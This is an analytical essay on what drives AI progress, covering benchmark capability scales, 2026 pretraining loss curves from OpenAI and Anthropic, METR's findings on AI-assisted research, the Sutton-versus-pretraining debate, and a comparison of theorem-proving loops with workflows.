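Loss covers only pretraining. To measure progress in what finished models can do, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope · (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers chose the numbers that best fit 1,324 published scores. The fit didn't use the models' release dates or how much compute they had used, yet the capability of the best models rose along a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

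With such a scale, one can ask how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the capability of an older one. Ho and colleagues put the answer at about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates, though they consider it broadly consistent with them. At the rate at which compute grew from 2012 to 2023, about 4.3 times a year, the estimates divide the credit as follows:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms' share of progress |
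|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | under 1.5× | under 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 34% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.5× | 38% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6× | 55% |

The sixfold figure is rough. If it were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the share could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. A single number also can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Outsiders also have to estimate the training compute of many commercial models.

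More importantly, the last row includes improvements that the other rows leave out. A benchmark score reflects reinforcement learning and the length of the model's reasoning as well as pretraining. Longer reasoning also uses more compute per answer, which isn't counted in training compute. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress in the last row is therefore compute that developers moved from training models to running them.

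OpenAI improved on GPT-4o, which scored 1.77, in two ways that make a rough natural experiment. GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model, scored 2.09. The reasoning model o3 scored 2.51, although its pretraining loss was about the same as GPT-4o's, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, GPT-4.5's gain equals about seven months of progress and o3's about 16. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored slightly above GPT-4.5, at 2.16.

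Ho and colleagues' results weaken the case for compute as the main cause of recent progress. They don't refute the idea that compute determines which methods win, since reinforcement learning can use enormous amounts of it. But a forecaster who knew in early 2024 only that compute would keep growing had no reason to favor o3's approach over GPT-4.5's.

### The loss curves of late 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders could not check how pretraining had progressed at the leading companies. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that the models had not trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, these losses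 are the best single record of progress.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the numbers within days in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis fits the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156, or 7.1 times as fast. METR has since estimated that the loss is falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the trend.

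Scaling laws predict the opposite. Under a power law, the yearly fall in loss is roughly

loss · b · ln(g)

where b is the exponent and g is the yearly growth of effective compute. If b and g stay the same, the fall gets smaller as the loss does. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, ln(g) would have to become about 7.1 times as large, which means raising g to the power of 7.1. If effective compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow about 90,000-fold a year, which nobody believes. If it had been growing by only 30% a year, a growth factor of 6.4 would be enough, and that is quite ordinary.

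The second case seems closer to what happened. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Better algorithms in that period may have made models cheaper to run without making them better at prediction. The graph's steep section begins with GPT-5.3.

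Some of the pattern could be an artifact. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, that the held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord distrusts the shape of the curve for reasons like these. If OpenAI didn't correct for the 2024 change in tokens, the early years could look flatter than they were, but that change can't have produced a break in 2026.

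On December 4, Jared Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but with a less clear break than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their curves can't show which one is ahead.

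Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. As evidence, he cites the low training compute of most 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was far below 10^26 FLOP in many cases, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run.

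### Why loss fell faster

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

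The doubling is uncertain. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks used, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that the team found most informative. The study's results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's curve, because the study covered a different company and measured capability instead of loss.

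A more mundane explanation, from a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all the accumulated improvements and use the larger computers it had built in the meantime. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2, enough time for another large run of three to four months.

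Larger runs alone would not have been enough. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, using five times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%, and OpenAI would have needed that increase in compute on top of its usual growth. In gw's account, the larger runs and the stored-up research arrived together, so their effects can't be separated using the published curve.

The Anthropic curve gives some support to gw. If help from AI had caused most of the break at OpenAI, we would expect a similarly sharp break at a company whose researchers rely on AI just as heavily. A backlog of unused work would produce a sharp break only at the company that had the backlog. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two curves, based on different data, and both causes may have contributed. Still, it is a reason not to treat the sevenfold figure as the amount by which AI has accelerated research.

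### Why capability scores show no such break

Capabilities did speed up earlier, on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The study fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later models. On those three measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. All three emphasize mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

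In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and found that each sped up once. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He asks why the first speedup should be attributed to reinforcement learning and the second to AI-assisted research, when the second could also be due to reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic. If he is right, METR's report attributes to AI assistance some gains that came from a change of training method.

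Neither break coincides with the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible reason in a research note on December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarizes. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model can improve at this while its pretraining loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their strength came from pretraining and how much from using output tokens well, and capability indices let models write as much as they need. Gains from the two sources could then add up to a fairly smooth line even if each came in bursts.

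The note's explanation is a hypothesis, and METR has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis fits the case of GPT-4o and o3, and Kaplan's statement that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised capability scores a lot but barely changed the loss. It doesn't yet explain why the steep fall in loss during 2026 didn't push the capability indices above their trend. A convincing test would measure how each model's scores rise as its answers get longer, then check whether those gains slowed when pretraining sped up.

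### What compute alone would have predicted

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2022 knew nothing about the future except that frontier training compute would keep growing about fivefold a year. They would have correctly expected large transformers, pretrained on text, to keep improving and to remain the basis of the leading systems. Critics who expected scaling to stall in 2022 made worse predictions.

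The loss forecast would have been poor. With an exponent of 0.050, fivefold growth in pretraining compute implies a loss about 20% lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4. OpenAI's graph shows that loss hardly changed over that period, then fell much more steeply than the forecaster would have expected for 2026. The exponent for OpenAI's code may differ from the one for ordinary text, but no single exponent produces a flat stretch followed by a steep one when compute grows steadily. The forecaster's mistake was to assume that developers would put the growing compute into pretraining.

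Even a correct forecast of loss would not have been enough to predict capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis.

Compute is an even worse predictor of which developers will have the best models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and fivefold annual growth from there gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026. Grok 4 was within a factor of two of that trend in 2025. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a fiftieth of the 2026 figure, yet some of them were among the best in the world. Ranking developers by the size of their training runs would have placed Anthropic far too low.

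The biggest omission was reasoning. A very broad version of the compute-scaling view covers it, because reinforcement learning and longer answers both use more compute. But growth in compute was no reason to expect that these methods would matter more than larger pretrained models in 2024 and 2025, or that pretraining would recover in 2026.

It is still unclear how much those discoveries depended on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns that algorithmic progress might be much slower if developers could no longer scale up training, because some improvements only appear at new scales. He counts METR's failure to find any coming bottleneck at Anthropic as evidence against this. Nobody has tested the possibility directly, because every leading laboratory's compute has grown in each year that it found better algorithms.

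## The current dispute over what to scale next

By 2025, most people at the leading AI companies agreed that methods able to use more compute would win, but they disagreed about which methods those were. Sutton expects agents that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, but many developers cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to keep building on language models. Both sides rely on the same principle, so it can't be used to choose between them.

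### Sutton's case against language models

In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation and improve with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale much further. If they do, he says, it will be another instance of the lesson.

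Sutton's main objection is that a language model has no way to tell whether it is right, because it learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen next. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a goal, so it can try something, see the result and keep correcting itself for as long as it runs. Sutton thinks this continued learning matters because of the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is too large for any training program to anticipate the particular clients, colleagues and habits an agent will encounter in a job, so the agent has to learn about them there.

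Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, had made a similar case that April. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. The paper divides recent AI into eras of simulation, human data and experience. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero found strategies that no person had taught them, but only in closed problems with exact rewards. In the era of human data, language models handled a wider range of tasks but lost the ability to discover new knowledge. In the era of experience, agents will act over months or years and learn from the consequences. For example, an agent would judge a cake recipe by whether people enjoyed the cake, not by an expert's opinion of the recipe.

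Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. An agent like this doesn't run out of data, because more compute gives it more experience. That works only where a computer can supply the experience. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug trial can't be completed overnight, and faster chips won't shorten the time it takes to see how patients respond.

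The paper calls the transition "imminent" but gives no date. Its prediction is also easier to confirm than Sutton's claim in the interview that language models, having no goal, were "starting in the wrong place". Silver and Sutton say the transition may have begun inside language models, citing DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning as evidence, so a language model that learned mostly from experience would confirm the paper's prediction.

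### Replies from supporters of pretraining

Patel replied that supporters of language models also expect most future compute to go into learning from experience. They think the agent should start as a language model because reinforcement learning works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. OpenAI's Universe agents, which began by clicking at random, succeeded too rarely. An agent that has read enough to get each click right half the time completes a ten-click task about once in a thousand attempts.

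Sutton conceded that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach. His strongest precedent is AlphaGo's successors, which stopped learning from human games and became stronger. But Go is an unusually favorable case, because even two random players produce a winner, so a program gets useful rewards from its first game. Most tasks outside games offer no such early rewards. By contrast, in OpenAI's early experience, pretrained models became general, while agents that learned from scratch did not.

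Supporters can also argue that pretraining is a general method, because nobody writes grammar or facts into the program and the same procedure can learn from any sequence of symbols. In 2019 Sutton counted statistical speech recognition as a victory for general methods, although it learned from recordings and transcripts of people. If learning from human data was general then, it's hard to see why it should count as built-in knowledge now. He would presumably answer that the supply of human data is limited. That is a reasonable basis for predicting a plateau, but it is a different argument from the one about knowledge that designers put in by hand.

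Language models already learn from some experience. Patel pointed to the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on problems with checkable answers. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation, but it has to learn how the physical world behaves. Programming is similar to mathematics, since an agent can run its code and see what happens. The disagreement is therefore mostly about tasks where the answer comes slowly, from people or the physical world.

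Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", a claim that has held up poorly. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time, which fitted the claim, but in 2026 it began to fall about seven times as fast. The companies don't disclose how much of their newer training text came from models, so it isn't clear whether human text caused the faster fall.

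### What the dissenters have built

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test the stronger version of the forecast. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes the plan as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). By September it had hired several of Silver's former colleagues, including three who worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that mastered the video game StarCraft II.

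Silver acknowledges what language models have achieved, saying in an NVIDIA announcement that researchers have "largely solved the easier problem of AI", which is to build systems that know what people know. Ineffable's funding makes it a much better test than a university project would be, because a lack of compute will be a less convincing excuse if it fails.

Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their aim of building a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The 20-watt target has no deadline. One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he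 and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their opinion of synthetic data is the easiest to check, because other developers already rely on such data.

### Sutskever and Hooker on the limits of scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, doubts that scaling any existing method is enough. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said another age of research would begin in 2026. He allowed a few years of error either way. He also predicted that scaling up AI models another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform their capabilities (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

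That prediction could be tested around the autumn of 2028, when the largest training runs will reach a hundred times their late-2025 size if they keep growing fivefold a year. The result will be hard to judge because nobody has defined what would count as a transformation. Developers will also have changed their methods by then, so a big improvement could come from research, as Sutskever expects, rather than from the extra compute.

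Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalize much worse than people do (机器之心, *Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that when a network generalizes well, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did, and that nothing in the usual training algorithm makes this happen. Patel considered the models' progress from simple sums to Olympiad problems a clear case of better generalization. Sutton answered that nobody knows what the models had seen in training, and that a problem with only one solution is a poor test of generalization.

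Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever founded in 2024, has revealed little about its method. 机器之心 reported in late August 2026 that SSI had published no research in two years. An investor had said its first model would come out that month, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI had also gained access to Vera Rubin, so an age of research evidently still needs a lot of compute.

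Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the returns to compute are becoming less predictable. Comparisons between companies in 2026 support her, since Anthropic reached the frontier with far less training compute than the trend implied. But returns can still be quite predictable within a single training recipe. Khatri and colleagues, for example, forecast the later results of their reinforcement-learning runs from the earlier ones. Compute may therefore remain useful for predicting how far a known method will improve, but become less useful for predicting which company or method will lead.

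### A measured contest in theorem proving

Unlike these disputes, a smaller one about *formal* theorem proving has already produced a direct comparison. In this field, a system writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Many developers run a language model inside a *workflow*, a fixed procedure in which it plans, splits the theorem into smaller lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple loop with enough compute could do as well.

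The loop, called h1, works like this:

1. The model edits a proof file. It can search Lean's library of known results and test fragments of a proof.
2. Lean checks every edit and returns errors and unproved goals.
3. When the model submits the file, or runs out of turns, a separate program checks the whole proof against the original statement.
4. If the proof fails, a language model summarizes the progress and mistakes so far, and the prover continues from the same file with that summary.
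5. The loop ends when a proof passes or the money runs out.

People designed the tools and instructions, but they did not tell the model how to divide up a proof. Most of the comparisons used the same model on both sides:

| Problems | Model | Workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 competition problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
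| FormalQualBench, 23 graduate-level theorems, 4-hour limit | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenGauss: 8 solved, $24.93 per success | 8 solved, $23.40 per success |
| FormalQualBench, 4-hour limit | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 9 solved, $101.09 per success | 8 solved, $18.14 per success |
| FormalQualBench, no time limit | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118.35 per success | 9 solved, $43.92 per success |
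| Five open problems posed by Paul Erdős | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% success rate, $317 per success | 82.5% success rate, $121 per success |

The solve counts are close to a tie, and h1 was cheaper in every row. The PutnamBench setup favored Goedel-Architect, which had four attempts at each problem and extra help from a second DeepSeek model, while h1 had one attempt. The OpenGauss comparison favored h1, because the table shows the best of four h1 runs. Those runs solved 6, 6, 7 and 8 theorems, so a typical run was slightly worse than OpenGauss.

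The Erdős comparison also leaves out a sixth problem, number 125, because h1 never solved it. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in half its attempts, while all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out. Including that problem reverses the order, with average success rates of about 72% for the workflow and 69% for h1. Moalla and colleagues blame the Lean interface for the timeouts rather than the simple loop. The workflow's published cost is also too low because it omits running AlphaProof, one of its components.

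A workflow showed its clearest advantage on BurnsidePrimeDegree, a theorem in group theory. MerLean split it into 32 parts and proved it in 3 hours and 12 minutes. Without that decomposition, h1 used the same model and more compute but still failed, in eleven attempts that cost $6,000 and took 255 hours in total.

Moalla and colleagues then gave h1 newer models. With Claude Opus 4.8, h1 solved 13 of the 23 FormalQualBench theorems, compared with MerLean's 10, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it solved 14, including BurnsidePrimeDegree. They call this the bitter lesson at work, because a better model improves the loop without any new design. But they acknowledge that a better model would probably improve MerLean too, and they did not test MerLean with either new model. The result shows that a newer model can help more than a workflow, but not that the workflow has stopped helping.

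Moalla and colleagues count only those two exceptions, Erdős 125 and BurnsidePrimeDegree, among the 707 problems on which they compared h1 with a workflow. However, 672 of the 707 come from PutnamBench, where the best systems now solve every problem, so a workflow has little room to show an advantage. Both exceptions are among the other 35. Workflows can also save time by running agents in parallel. The workflow Numina solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in about 65 hours of summed running time, while h1 took about 161 hours. Numina used a mix of models, some of which may have been faster.

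Human design also mattered a great deal inside the loop. AxProverBase is another simple loop, but it rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a $20 limit per problem, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while h1 solved 69. That gap is far larger than any between h1 and the workflows. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that people designed h1's tools by hand, and suggest that models may eventually build their own.

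The results also bear on Sutton's dispute with Patel. Silver and Sutton had presented AlphaProof as an early success of learning from experience. It proved 50 of 100 formal conjectures with known solutions. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general language model, h1 matched that total for under an estimated $0.30 per problem, and it later reached 64. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled eight problems listed as open, out of 236 it attempted. Systems that started from human data have now proved some new theorems, using Lean to detect errors. Silver and Sutton had written that such theorems lie beyond existing human data.

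Both sides can still cite this result as support. A pretrained model was clearly a good place to start, but it needed feedback from a source other than human text to finish the proofs. It also did not learn in Sutton's sense, because its parameters stayed fixed and only the proof file and a written summary carried over from one round to the next. Sutton had also already treated mathematics as a separate case.

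### Observations that would count against each position

Most of these forecasts have no deadline, so their supporters could defend them indefinitely. The tests below use the end of 2029, which leaves time for Ineffable to train several systems and for Sutskever's hundredfold increase to arrive:

| Forecast | Date made | Evidence against it by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton: agents that learn from experience will overtake language models | September 2025 | Pretrained models keep improving after human text runs short, and no agent trained without human data competes with them outside games and simulations |
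| Silver and Sutton: experience will far exceed human data as a source of training | April 2025 | Developers still get most of their improvement from text that people wrote or answers that people judged |
| Patel's reply: language models are the right place to start | September 2025 | An agent that starts from nothing overtakes a pretrained one on open-ended tasks, with equal total compute |
| Sutskever: a hundredfold increase in scale will not transform capabilities | November 2025 | A model of that size, built much like those of 2025, does whole kinds of work that they could not do |
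| Hooker: returns to compute are becoming less predictable | By 2026 | Several companies publish forecasts of test scores before large runs and repeatedly come close, even after changing methods |
| Moalla and colleagues: newer models will shrink the remaining advantage of workflows | October 2026 | Workflows keep or widen their lead on hard problems when both sides use the same new model |

One experiment could settle the first and third rows. A laboratory would give two agents the same tasks, rewards and total compute, starting one from a language model and the other from random parameters. The first agent's total would include the compute used for pretraining. The pretrained agent would almost certainly lead at the beginning, as methods with more human knowledge usually do. Sutton's forecast requires the other agent to improve faster as compute increases, and the laboratory could check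 for that well before that agent caught up. The tasks would have to be ones on which the untrained agent succeeds at least occasionally, since an agent that never earns a reward shows no trend to extrapolate.
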